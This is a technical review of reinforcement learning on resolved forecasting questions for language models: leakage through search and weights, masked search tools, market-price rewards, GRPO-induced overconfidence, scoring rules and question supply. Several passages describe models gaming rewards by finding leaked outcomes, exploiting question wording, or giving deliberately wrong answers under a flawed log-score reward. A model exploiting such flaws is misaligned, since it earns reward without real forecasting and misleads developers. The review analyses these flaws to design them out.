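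*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that language models could reliably reproduce the final decisions in disputed cases from information available before the vote was final. The models were much worse at predicting which markets would end in dispute. A developer building a training set can avoid having to predict disputes by waiting to see which questions are challenged and dropping them.

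A vaguely worded question may have no outcome. "Will relations between India and China improve this year?" depends on what counts as an improvement, and two sensible resolvers could disagree. Question writers can reduce this problem by setting precise criteria before anyone makes a forecast and discarding questions that remain unclear. Bosse and colleagues generated 14,073 questions and kept only 1,499 after filtering and removing duplicates. Even then, expert forecasters who reviewed 149 of them rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

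Late reports cause a different problem. Suppose a question asks whether hackers will break into a company's systems by 30 June. They break in on 20 June, but the company only admits it in September. A resolver that checks in July will record a "no" and penalize the forecasters who were right. Waiting longer reduces such errors but delays the reward or forces the developer to drop the question. The question could instead ask whether the company will announce a break-in by 30 June. That is easier to resolve, but it trains the model to predict announcements rather than break-ins.

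People want advice on questions like "If I do X, will I regret it?", but these are even harder to verify. If the person never does X, the question has no outcome. If they do, there is usually no public record of how they feel about it, and their feelings may change over the years. They also never find out how the alternative would have gone. A developer could ask a language model to play the person and report any regret, but then the reward has all the weaknesses of a model judge. "Will I still be in this job in a year?" is easy to check but leaves out most of what the person wanted to know.

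Forecasters can influence some of the events they predict. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has many questions like whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. Paleka and colleagues point out that Manifold suggests people bet on their own goals as motivation. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail could lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If developers trained a model on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, they would reward it for self-fulfilling predictions as much as for insight. Xu and colleagues list this feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the field's open problems.

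Training on past events removes this risk because the outcome is fixed before the model makes its forecast. But because the answer already exists, developers have to hide it from the model.

### How the answer leaks

A model that finds the outcome can earn nearly the full reward by repeating it. This does more harm in reinforcement learning than in a test, because rollouts in which the model finds the outcome score better than the others, so training strengthens whatever searches led to it.

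The answer may already be in the model's weights. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank. If its training data include commentary from 2022, the model can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the statement. Studies cited in *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably help. Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the safe limit of its knowledge, because the developer's stated cutoff may be a few months too early.

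Search results are the other main source of leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and searched for evidence on Google and DuckDuckGo. They used each search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after the question opened. A language model rated about 100 pages per question for information from after that date. Its ratings matched human ratings exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of the disagreements were small.

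| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a strong clue or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Directly revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

El Lahib and colleagues describe several ways in which this happens:

- Publishers edit pages without changing the original date. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry links to new ones. A 2016 article appeared next to a headline about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
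- Some pages have no reliable date. One page gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Omissions can be informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

To measure the effect, they gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions on which the Google search had revealed the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.108 with pages that contained a strong clue or the answer, and 0.242 with clean ones. With no pages it was 0.244, so the clean pages hardly helped. The effect would be smaller across all questions, since these 93 had the worst leaks. But the result shows how easily a model could earn more reward from leaked answers than from evidence.

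A search engine can leak information about later events even when the pages it returns contain none, because it ranks old pages using what people have cared about since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. Filters that check pages for later facts cannot catch this. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword search or older ranking models, though these may find less useful evidence.

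A question's inclusion in a set of resolved questions can also reveal its answer. Suppose a set compiled in 2025 includes "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved to "no" by 2025, and a forecaster who knows when the set was compiled can infer that answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection, and at least 10% in another, similarly revealed their answers. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the set was compiled.

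Questions written from later news articles have a related flaw. News mostly covers things that happened, so a very specific question is likely to resolve "yes". One such question asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this type and gave it no articles. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model in training could also earn rewards by learning the question writer's habits. Turtel and colleagues reduce this risk by writing questions only from material published before the forecast date.

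Training can also leak answers from one question to another. A model trained on a question about who won an election gets a strong hint about who won the winning party's primary. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues object that the model then always has information about recent events and is trained only on short-range forecasts.

### Search tools that stop at the forecast date

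The simplest defence is to give the model a fixed packet of articles collected in advance. But the model then cannot look for anything missing from the packet and gets no practice at searching. Some developers instead build a time-masked environment, a set of search tools that return only what was available on the forecast date.

One design gives the model something like a cached copy of the internet. Its search tool covers a news archive and old versions of Wikipedia, and web pages open as dated snapshots from the Wayback Machine. Financial data and figures on the popularity of search terms stop at the forecast date. These tools work much like ordinary ones but are a little less convenient. A snapshot saved in March cannot contain edits made in June, but snapshots are less complete than the live web, and a news archive may still rank its articles using information from after the forecast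 date.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let their model search the live web and filter what comes back. They trained it on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket. Search results and web pages have to pass three layers:

1. A blocklist excludes prediction markets and sites that copy them.
2. A date filter drops results from after the forecast date and deletes individual lines that mention later facts.
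3. A language model, Claude Haiku, reads what remains and decides whether to keep it, given the question and the forecast date.

The third layer is meant to catch undated pages and indirect hints. Afifi and colleagues compared five models for this job on labelled examples, and only Haiku made no mistakes. The others tended to throw away good evidence.

Their published examples suggest that Haiku may sometimes do so too. One question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filter rejected a Wikipedia article about his withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and a page from the American Iranian Council. Left with old material, the model searched for his positions in the 2024 election campaign and forecast a 20% chance. The meeting did not happen, and the forecast earned a reward of 0.96 out of 1 even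 though the research was about two years out of date.

Filtering can also bias the evidence that remains. Suppose an article suggested that an event would happen, and the publisher later updated it to say the event did not happen. A filter removes the whole page, including the part that would have misled a forecaster at the time, so, as Paleka and colleagues point out, the question looks easier than it was.

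Ma and colleagues use a filter that receives the search results and the forecast date but not the question, so its decisions cannot depend on the answer. In their audit, 1.37% of the results that passed the filter still contained information from after the forecast date. Their system allows up to 20 results per forecast, and if leaks were spread evenly and independently, about 24% of forecasts with 20 results would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many reveal nothing useful, so the harm is likely to be smaller than that figure suggests. Even so, a model trained on thousands of questions would have many chances to benefit from leaks.

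### Rewarding agreement with the market

A developer could also reward the model for matching a prediction market's price instead of predicting the outcome. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

The market price is available on the day of the forecast, so nobody has to wait for the event or look up what happened. It also gives a far less noisy reward than the outcome does, because a forecast of 70% gets the same reward whether or not the event happens. Market prices can also be good training targets. Kota cites a study of five American presidential elections in which they were closer than polls to the eventual result 74% of the time.

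But a model trained this way learns the crowd's opinion, including its mistakes. Suppose the market price is 0.7 and the true probability is 0.9. With a squared penalty in both cases, where lower is better, the two rewards favour different forecasts:

| Forecast | Penalty measured against the price | Average penalty measured against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

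If models were rewarded for matching the market's forecast, a model that had worked out the true probability would lose reward whenever the market was wrong. With outcome rewards, that model would get more reward over many such questions than one that copied the market.

A similar problem arises if developers reward outcomes but let the model see the price. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved towards the crowd's forecast when it could see the price, and none reliably beat that forecast. Hiding the price worsened the leading models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the size of any training effect the researchers measured. They therefore hide the price during training so that the model has to rely on its own research and prior knowledge.

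Hiding the price does not fully remove the crowd's opinion, because heavily traded questions attract a lot of public commentary and a model with a search tool can look up what other people expect. Relying on those expectations may earn good rewards on a famous election, but it will help little on a question that nobody has written about.

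## What a model can learn from a single uncertain outcome

Even when the resolver is right and nothing has leaked, chance can make a good forecast score badly. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, call forecasting challenging for this kind of training because the outcomes are so noisy. The third premise is that a model can learn from these outcomes anyway. In theory it can, because luck averages out over many questions, but in practice this depends on how the developer computes the reward, how many separate events the questions cover, and what the training changes in the model.

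### Why an honest forecast scores best on average

Suppose an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster states *p*. With probability *q* the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the score is *p*². The expected score is therefore:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasting the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 are both off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 and raises the expected score to 0.25.

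For a one-off event such as an election, "true probability" means the best forecast anyone could make from the available evidence. Ye and colleagues distinguish two such forecasts, one based on everything published by the forecast date and one based only on what the model found. They prove that a model's expected shortfall from the first is the sum of two gaps, one from missing evidence and one from misjudging the evidence it has. The same reward can therefore improve both the model's searches and its probabilities, although a single score isn't enough to tell which was at fault.

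### One event and three forecasts

Now suppose that the model makes three rollouts on an event with a true probability of 0.7, and they end in forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The reward is one minus the Brier score. Subtracting the group's average reward gives these advantages:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average (70% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.133 | +0.267 | −0.013 |
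| 0.7 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| 0.9 | +0.107 | −0.293 | −0.013 |

Over many such questions, the correct forecast of 0.7 has the highest average advantage, so training favours it. On any single question, however, training favours 0.9 most if the event happens and 0.5 most if it does not. Since the event has a 70% chance of happening, there is a 70% chance that a single outcome gives the highest reward to the overconfident rollout, which forecast 0.9.

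Subtracting the group average removes some of the luck. The three rewards average 0.883 if the event happens and 0.483 if it does not, and that difference does not help in choosing between the forecasts. Luck still affects how the forecasts compare with each other, and only more questions can average that out.

Suppose each question in a series has a 70% chance of resolving "yes", and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.9. The forecaster closer to the share of questions that resolve "yes" gets the better score, so 0.9 wins if that share is above 80%. After ten questions, the 0.9 forecaster is still ahead about 15% of the time and tied about 23%.

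Statisticians often ask for a gap of two standard errors before they treat a difference as more than luck. On each question, the difference between the two scores averages (*p* − *q*)² and has a standard deviation of 2|*p* − *q*|√(*q*(1 − *q*)). The expected gap reaches two standard errors after this many questions:

*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*) / (*p* − *q*)²

Telling a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.9 takes about 84 questions, and telling 0.7 from 0.75 takes about 1,340. If each question helped correct only one mistaken habit, 7,000 training questions could correct about 80 errors of the larger size but only five of the smaller size. A model may learn faster than this because one question can help correct several habits, such as general overconfidence and a tendency to overrate dramatic news. It will still correct large errors much sooner than small ones.

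### Why more rollouts do not help

In mathematics, a developer can get more information from a problem by sampling more rollouts, because each attempt gets its own check. If one method works in 70% of attempts and another in 50%, enough attempts on the same problem will show which method is better.

Eight forecasts of one event are all scored against the same outcome, which depends partly on chance. If a likely event doesn't happen, all the high forecasts score badly, and the same would be true of 800 forecasts. More rollouts provide more lines of reasoning to compare, but they don't reduce the effect of luck on the outcome. A run with 1,000 questions and eight rollouts on each produces 8,000 scores from only 1,000 outcomes.

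Forecasting has an advantage over mathematics because forecasts of the same event nearly always differ and so get different rewards. If every rollout in a group solves an easy mathematics problem, the model has nothing to learn from them. Mantic, a forecasting company, makes this point in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), and trained its model with groups of only eight rollouts. But a difference in reward is not always informative. In a very large group, a weak model will probably produce one forecast near 0% and another near 100%, and one of them will get the highest reward whether or not the event happens.

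Reusing an event with different forecast dates has a similar limit. Ye and colleagues show that one outcome can properly score forecasts from several dates, because the best forecast on each date depends only on the evidence available then. Their 3,965 tasks let the model practice with different evidence but drew on only 1,028 outcomes. Even fewer outcomes may be independent, since the same chance factors can affect related events, such as several races on one election night.

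Developers can get more information from each event by asking for a number or a date. A question about whether a law will pass by June has two possible outcomes. If they ask when it will pass, and it passes in March, they can also reward a model that expected March over one that expected May. The date is still a single draw, but it rules out more forecasts than a yes or no would.

### How standard GRPO rewards overconfidence

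The advantages above come from subtracting the group's average reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. This keeps the updates from different questions at a similar size. In forecasting, it also changes which forecast does best on average:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average (70% and 30%) |
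|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.34 | +1.16 | −0.59 |
| 0.7 | +0.27 | +0.12 | +0.22 |
| 0.9 | +1.07 | −1.28 | +0.36 |

The forecast of 0.9 now beats the correct forecast on average. The three rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.10 if the event happens and 0.23 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges 0.9's modest gain when the event happens relative to its heavy loss when the event does not, and under the Brier score that loss is what discourages overconfidence.

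*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified this error and showed that it reinforces itself. The distortion is small when the model's current forecasts are spread evenly over all probabilities, and it grows as they cluster at one end.

A rough calculation shows how extreme the forecasts can become. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. If the forecasts cluster closely around some value *m*, dividing by the standard deviation makes training push them toward the true odds multiplied by *m*/(1 − *m*), under both the Brier and log scores. If the true probability is 70% and the forecasts cluster around 70%, training pushes them toward about 84%. Once they reach 84%, the target rises to 93%, then to 97%, and it keeps rising until the forecasts are as extreme as the format allows.

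Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of "yes", and each question got one random answer at that rate. A very simple model chose a probability from 1% to 99% for each category and received the log score as its reward. When they divided the rewards by their standard deviation during training, the model eventually predicted 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. Without the division, its forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated.

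They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the results of real laboratory experiments. The model had to forecast whether reducing the activity of one gene in a cell would strongly affect a group of other genes. In the results below, discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case.

| Questions | Divided by standard deviation? | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
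|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Yes | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Simulated | No | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene experiments | Yes | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments | No | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The simulation is also good evidence that a model can learn from single outcomes. Each question had only one random answer, yet without the division the model recovered the true rates almost exactly. But the task was easy because each category was labelled and contained about 500 questions. With real events, a model has to work out which past cases resemble the present one. Bereket and Leskovec also warn that the calibrated forecasts in the gene experiment may not reflect careful reasoning about uncertainty in the model's written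 text.

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible answers. They prove that subtracting the group average leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. It only shrinks the update slightly, by a factor of 1 − 1/*G* for a group of *G* rollouts, or 7/8 for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces the true probability *q*(*k*) of each answer *k* with a distorted target:

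target(*k*) ∝ *q*(*k*) / (*σ*(*k*) + *ε*)

Here *σ*(*k*) is the standard deviation of the rewards when *k* turns out to be the answer, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example with three forecasts, the formula gives a target of about 0.84, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.7. When there are several possible answers, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability from one answer to another.

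The proof about division assumes very large groups, and both results assume the model's evidence is fixed. They therefore don't guarantee that a model that also learns to search will be well calibrated. To test the effect of division, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, with Brier rewards and with log rewards. For each reward, they compared a run that divided by the standard deviation with one that did not, and kept everything else the same.

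Under both rewards, dividing made the Brier and log scores steadily worse as training went on. The model's most likely answer was right about as often as before. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than discrimination, and the forecasts became too extreme. The test used only one base model, but Bereket and Leskovec's experiments found the same kind of failure with different models and data.

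Developers can fix this simply by leaving out the division, as Chandak and colleagues and Mantic had already done. More data would not have helped, because averaging over many questions removes noise but not a consistent bias.

### Choosing a scoring rule

Proper scoring rules all reward honest forecasts, but they weight errors differently. Suppose a forecaster says 46% when the true probability is 50%, or 1% when it is 5%. Both forecasts are off by four percentage points, so the Brier score penalizes the two errors equally on average. The log score penalizes the second error about 13 times as heavily as the first. A model trained for a limited time will therefore learn different things from the two rules.

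Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper rules as rewards. They trained gpt-oss-120b with each one on the same 7,076 resolved questions, for the same number of steps and with eight rollouts per question. They did not divide by the standard deviation. Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), and two beta scores, which give extra weight to chosen ranges of probability. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%. The results on 965 new questions were:

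| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
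| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the model's Brier score, which is further evidence that a model can learn from outcomes despite the noise. The Brier reward produced the best Brier score and discrimination, and the log reward produced the best log score and calibration. But their Brier scores differ by only 0.0005, and the main comparison used one training run per reward, so these results give little reason to prefer either.

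Beta(8,8) did clearly worse. A likely reason is that only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes", so many useful distinctions were between low probabilities, where this rule gives weak rewards. The model trained on it also wrote about seven times as much text as the one trained on the spherical score, so the two runs used different amounts of computation.

The Brier score may still be the safer choice because its worst penalty is limited. Mantic found training more stable with it than with the log score, and suggests the limited range makes updates less noisy. Developers who use the log score usually limit its penalties too, but this can make the rule slightly improper. Ye and colleagues show that if the score treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance can expect a better score by reporting zero. The possible gain is tiny, so this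 matters little in practice.

The choice of reward matters more for open-ended questions. Chandak and colleagues use a reward, also described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. A model that states its answer's true chance *s* of being right earns *s*² on average, so its average reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

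Replacing the Brier score with the log score would break this incentive. A model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero, and receive a reward of exactly zero. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. Deliberately wrong answers would therefore receive a higher average reward than any answer with accurately stated confidence and less than about a 65% chance of being right.

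### Where single outcomes failed

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, tested how random outcomes affect training, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Levy chose problems with answers from 25 to 75 and trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One got a higher reward the closer its answer was to the correct one. For the second, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage chance and scored the model against the result of one random draw. If the answer was 70, the model was scored against 100 with a probability of 70% and against 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for using the right format.

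The first version matched the original answers about 75% of the time, and the format-only version about 67.5%. The version trained on random draws averaged about 65% after 512 examples, so the noisy rewards were on average slightly worse than rewards that carried no information about the answers. In a separate experiment, Levy trained models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and let them read old versions of Wikipedia. The models ended up giving every question a 50% chance. Levy had more success using market prices as the target.

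These results are weaker evidence against outcome rewards than they first appear. Levy used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, and he has since noted in the thesis that this weakens its results on outcomes. In the mathematics test, the division would have pushed answers from the correct 70 towards 100, which counted as wrong. The division does not obviously explain the forecasts of 50%, since it usually makes forecasts more extreme. The small number of questions or the difficulty of using the search tool may have mattered more for those forecasts.

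Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied a setting with far more data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winner of an American football game from the state of play at a given point. *iWinRNFL* (2017), which presents an earlier statistical model for the same problem, explains that a team with a 70% chance of winning should win about 700 times if the game could be replayed from that point 1,000 times. Since nobody can replay a game, analysts have to check calibration over many games instead.

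A single result can be misleading about how good a forecast was. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, simulated evenly matched games and found that in half of them, the losing team had at least a 66% chance of winning at some point. A reward based on the final result would penalise a model for correctly favouring the losing team at those moments.

When Singh and colleagues rewarded the model with the Brier score against the actual result, its calibration got worse. They give two reasons. Each result is one noisy draw, so training pulls the model towards whichever team happened to win. Training also changes the written reasoning before the forecast, which became incoherent over time. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a forecast succeeds by luck, training strengthens any bad arguments that led to it.

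They replaced the actual result with the share of past teams that won from a similar state of play. If that share is 70%, the model is scored against 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. In the example with three forecasts, this gives advantages of −0.013, +0.027 and −0.013, the same as the averages in the first table. A single question then provides the reward that would otherwise require averaging over many questions.

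Singh and colleagues also tested two versions in which training could not change the reasoning. In the first, the model gave a probability without reasoning. It became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading model with no special training. In the second, the model wrote out its reasoning, but training adjusted only the final forecast. Its reasoning stayed coherent and supported its forecasts.

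This success gives only limited support to the wider argument. A simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score as the trained model, so the model had learned little beyond what the table contained. The purpose of using resolved questions was to improve the model's reasoning directly, and a method that protects the reasoning from training cannot do that.

The method also depends on having many similar cases. Football produces thousands of comparable situations every season, but wars, mergers and elections are much less alike. Xu and colleagues point out that grouping cases by similarity adds its own noise. A narrow group contains too few cases for a reliable average, while a broad one mixes cases with different true probabilities.

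Even in football, the averages are less reliable than the number of plays suggests, because all the plays in one game share the same final result. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) uses simulated games to show how hard it is to fit these models to such noisy and highly correlated data. A group of rollouts also shares one outcome.

### The comparison with next-token prediction

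Supporters of training on outcomes answer worries about noise by pointing out that language models already learn from noisy targets when they learn to predict the next token in a text. After "She ordered a cup of", the next word might be "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time, but each text contains only one of them. When a model gives the right probabilities, the text will still often contain a less likely word, or even a typing error. The model can learn anyway because the noise averages out over many examples.

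The analogy holds for the basic statistics. Next-token training uses the log score, so the best prediction on average is the true probability, as it is in forecasting. When the model gives "tea" a probability of 70%, each "tea" pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.3, and each "coffee" pushes it down with a strength of 0.7. Since "tea" appears 70% of the time, the pushes cancel on average. Developers also make the updates smaller towards the end of training, so that no single example has much effect. They can do the same when they train on outcomes.

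The analogy is weaker when it comes to how an outcome changes the model. In next-token training, the text supplies the words before each prediction, and the calculation shows exactly how to adjust the probability of every possible next word. In RLVR, the model writes hundreds of words of its own reasoning and gets one reward for all of them. The reward does not show which words helped, so training has to estimate this by comparing rollouts, and luck affects every comparison. An unlucky outcome can therefore discourage sound reasoning, which is not a problem in ordinary next-token training.

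There is some evidence that the difference matters. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict given answers much as next-token training does. On decision-making tasks, supervised fine-tuning improved calibration, while RLVR worsened it.

A developer could make the analogy fit better by training the model to predict "yes" or "no" without any reasoning. That would probably help calibration, but the model would no longer learn from the outcomes how to reason through a question.

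Resolved questions also provide far fewer training targets than ordinary text. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, and nearly every token is a separate target. A resolved question provides one outcome, however much the model reads and writes before its forecast. The forecasting experiments of Turtel, Ye and Mantic used between about 1,000 and 10,000 questions or events, enough to correct large and common errors but not many small ones. How much more a model can learn by averaging over outcomes depends on how many independent questions developers can find.

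## How many usable questions the world's records yield

A language model can write several questions from one news article, so questions are easy to produce. The fourth premise, that resolved questions are plentiful, also depends on how many independent events they cover and how much a model can still learn from each one.

### Ten questions about one election

Suppose a developer writes ten questions asking who will win an American presidential election and who will win each of nine closely fought states. If the polls underestimate one party everywhere, a forecaster who relies on them will probably get most of the ten wrong. Because the ten outcomes are strongly correlated, a model learns less from them than it would from ten unrelated ones.

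Statisticians measure this with an effective sample size. If a group contains *m* questions, and the chance part of each pair of outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth this many independent questions:

effective number = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair count as about 1.8 independent outcomes, and ten that always match count as one.

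The formula describes how well a group of questions averages out luck, but asking about the same event on several dates can also improve training. In the AlphaBet experiments, Ye and colleagues compared training on 1,028 events at several forecast dates each, 3,965 tasks in all, with training on the same events at one date each. Both runs had the same number of rollouts per step. They tested the models on later events, using a Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all possible answers and runs from 0 (best) to 2. The score was 0.731 before training, 0.668 after training with one date per event and 0.626 with several. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the extra dates improved the score less, from 0.540 to 0.528.

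Since the extra dates added no new outcomes, the gain probably came from practice with different evidence and from repeating each task less often. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, when there is little evidence, and smallest in the last three days.

Many events are also of little use for training. The AlphaBet events come from a collection that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forecast-Dojo*. They started with 13,671 resolved Polymarket events from June 2025 to February 2026 and kept the 9,051 that stayed open for at least eight days. Only 1,965 of those had enough trading for the market price to be reliable. Next they dropped events whose price already implied a nearly certain outcome or showed little clear movement, which left 1,777. Finally, they dropped events for which their news archive held too little evidence or gave away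 the outcome, which left 1,338.

The trading filter removed the most events, but a developer who trains on outcomes does not need a reliable market price. The last two filters matter more for training, because a model learns little from a nearly certain outcome, and without evidence it can learn little beyond the base rate. Together, these two filters removed about a third of the events that reached them. At that rate, about 6,200 of the 9,051 events would be usable without the trading filter, though rarely traded events probably get less news coverage, so fewer of them would pass.

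### From a news article to a question

Prediction markets depend on people to write questions, which keeps the number low. Their subjects are also lopsided. Chandak and colleagues note that all the main platforms have too much American politics, and that Polymarket favours cryptocurrency prices while Kalshi favours sport. They built their own training set, OpenForesight, from news articles instead:

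1. They collected 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. The articles came from five outlets, including CNN and the Hindustan Times, through a public archive that stores monthly snapshots of news sites.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted three questions from each article. Each draft had background, resolution criteria and a short answer taken word for word from the article.
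3. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, checked that the article fully supported the answer, that the question looked forward in time, and that it had one definite answer by the publication date.
4. If several questions from an article passed, the second model kept the best one.
5. It then looked for hints that revealed the answer and replaced them with general wording. A simple text search removed any question that still contained the answer.
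6. The researchers dropped questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024.

| After this step | Questions left | Share of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 744,963 | 100% |
| Checking for a valid, unique answer | 295,274 | 40% |
| Keeping one question per article | 157,260 | 21% |
| Removing hints | 150,500 | 20% |
| Dropping numerical answers | 62,279 | 8% |
| Dropping questions resolved before 2024 | 52,183 | 7% |

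Most rejected drafts failed because the article did not clearly settle the question. More than 40% of the questions that reached step 5 contained the answer, even though the first model had been instructed not to include it. Rewriting fixed most of them, so this step removed few questions.

The numerical filter removed more than half of the questions that had passed every earlier check. It excluded them because names are easier to mark than quantities, so a developer with a suitable scoring rule for numbers could keep many of them.

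A stronger question-writing model also produces more usable questions per article. For a small validation set, Chandak and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini-high and ended up with 207 questions from 500 articles, or 41%, compared with 25% for the training set before the date filter. The stronger model cost about ten times as much as the one used for the training set.

Yes-or-no questions need a further correction, because questions written from news tend to resolve "yes". Some researchers add slightly altered copies that resolve "no", which Paleka and colleagues call an incomplete fix. Adding these copies also doubles the number of questions without adding any events.

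The archive behind Forecast-Dojo holds 18.8 million English-language news articles from 15 months. If about a fifth of them produced a usable question, as in OpenForesight, the total would be nearly four million, but news is repetitive, so the questions could overlap. While building the archive, Ye and colleagues removed 5.6 million of 26.3 million articles because another article with the same title had appeared within a week. Reports of the same event under different headlines remain, and each can produce its own question, even when only one question is kept per article, as Chandak and colleagues did.

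Publishers also limit the supply. Chandak and colleagues used an archive that Reuters and the Associated Press do not allow to copy their articles, and many other established outlets have blocked such copying since 2025.

### Poor questions can make a model worse

Chandak and colleagues tested whether the filtering was worth the trouble by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions:

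- 30,000 questions with no filtering made the model worse at forecasting than it had been before training.
- 30,000 questions with the hints removed made it better.
- 10,000 questions that had passed every filter led to higher accuracy and a better Brier score than the 30,000 with only the hints removed.

They suspect that the unfiltered questions taught the model shortcuts, such as looking for the answer in the wording, that stopped working on clean questions. The second and third sets are harder to compare because all 10,000 fully filtered questions came from *Forbes*, so some of the difference may be due to the source rather than the filters.

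The final training set still contains weak questions. When another model read each question together with its source article, it gave the expected answer 95% of the time, so most of the answers match the articles. This check didn't test whether anyone could have forecast the answers, or whether the event had already happened when the article appeared. For their test questions, Chandak and colleagues used the stronger question writer, checked with a search-equipped model that each question had an answer and when it resolved, and then reviewed the remaining questions by hand. This left 302 of 1,000 questions. Because of the cost, they did not run the more complex date checks on the training set.

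More questions do help if they are reasonably clean. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept improving as Chandak and colleagues increased the share of OpenForesight they trained it on. Evidently, 52,000 questions were not too many for a small model with no previous reinforcement learning.

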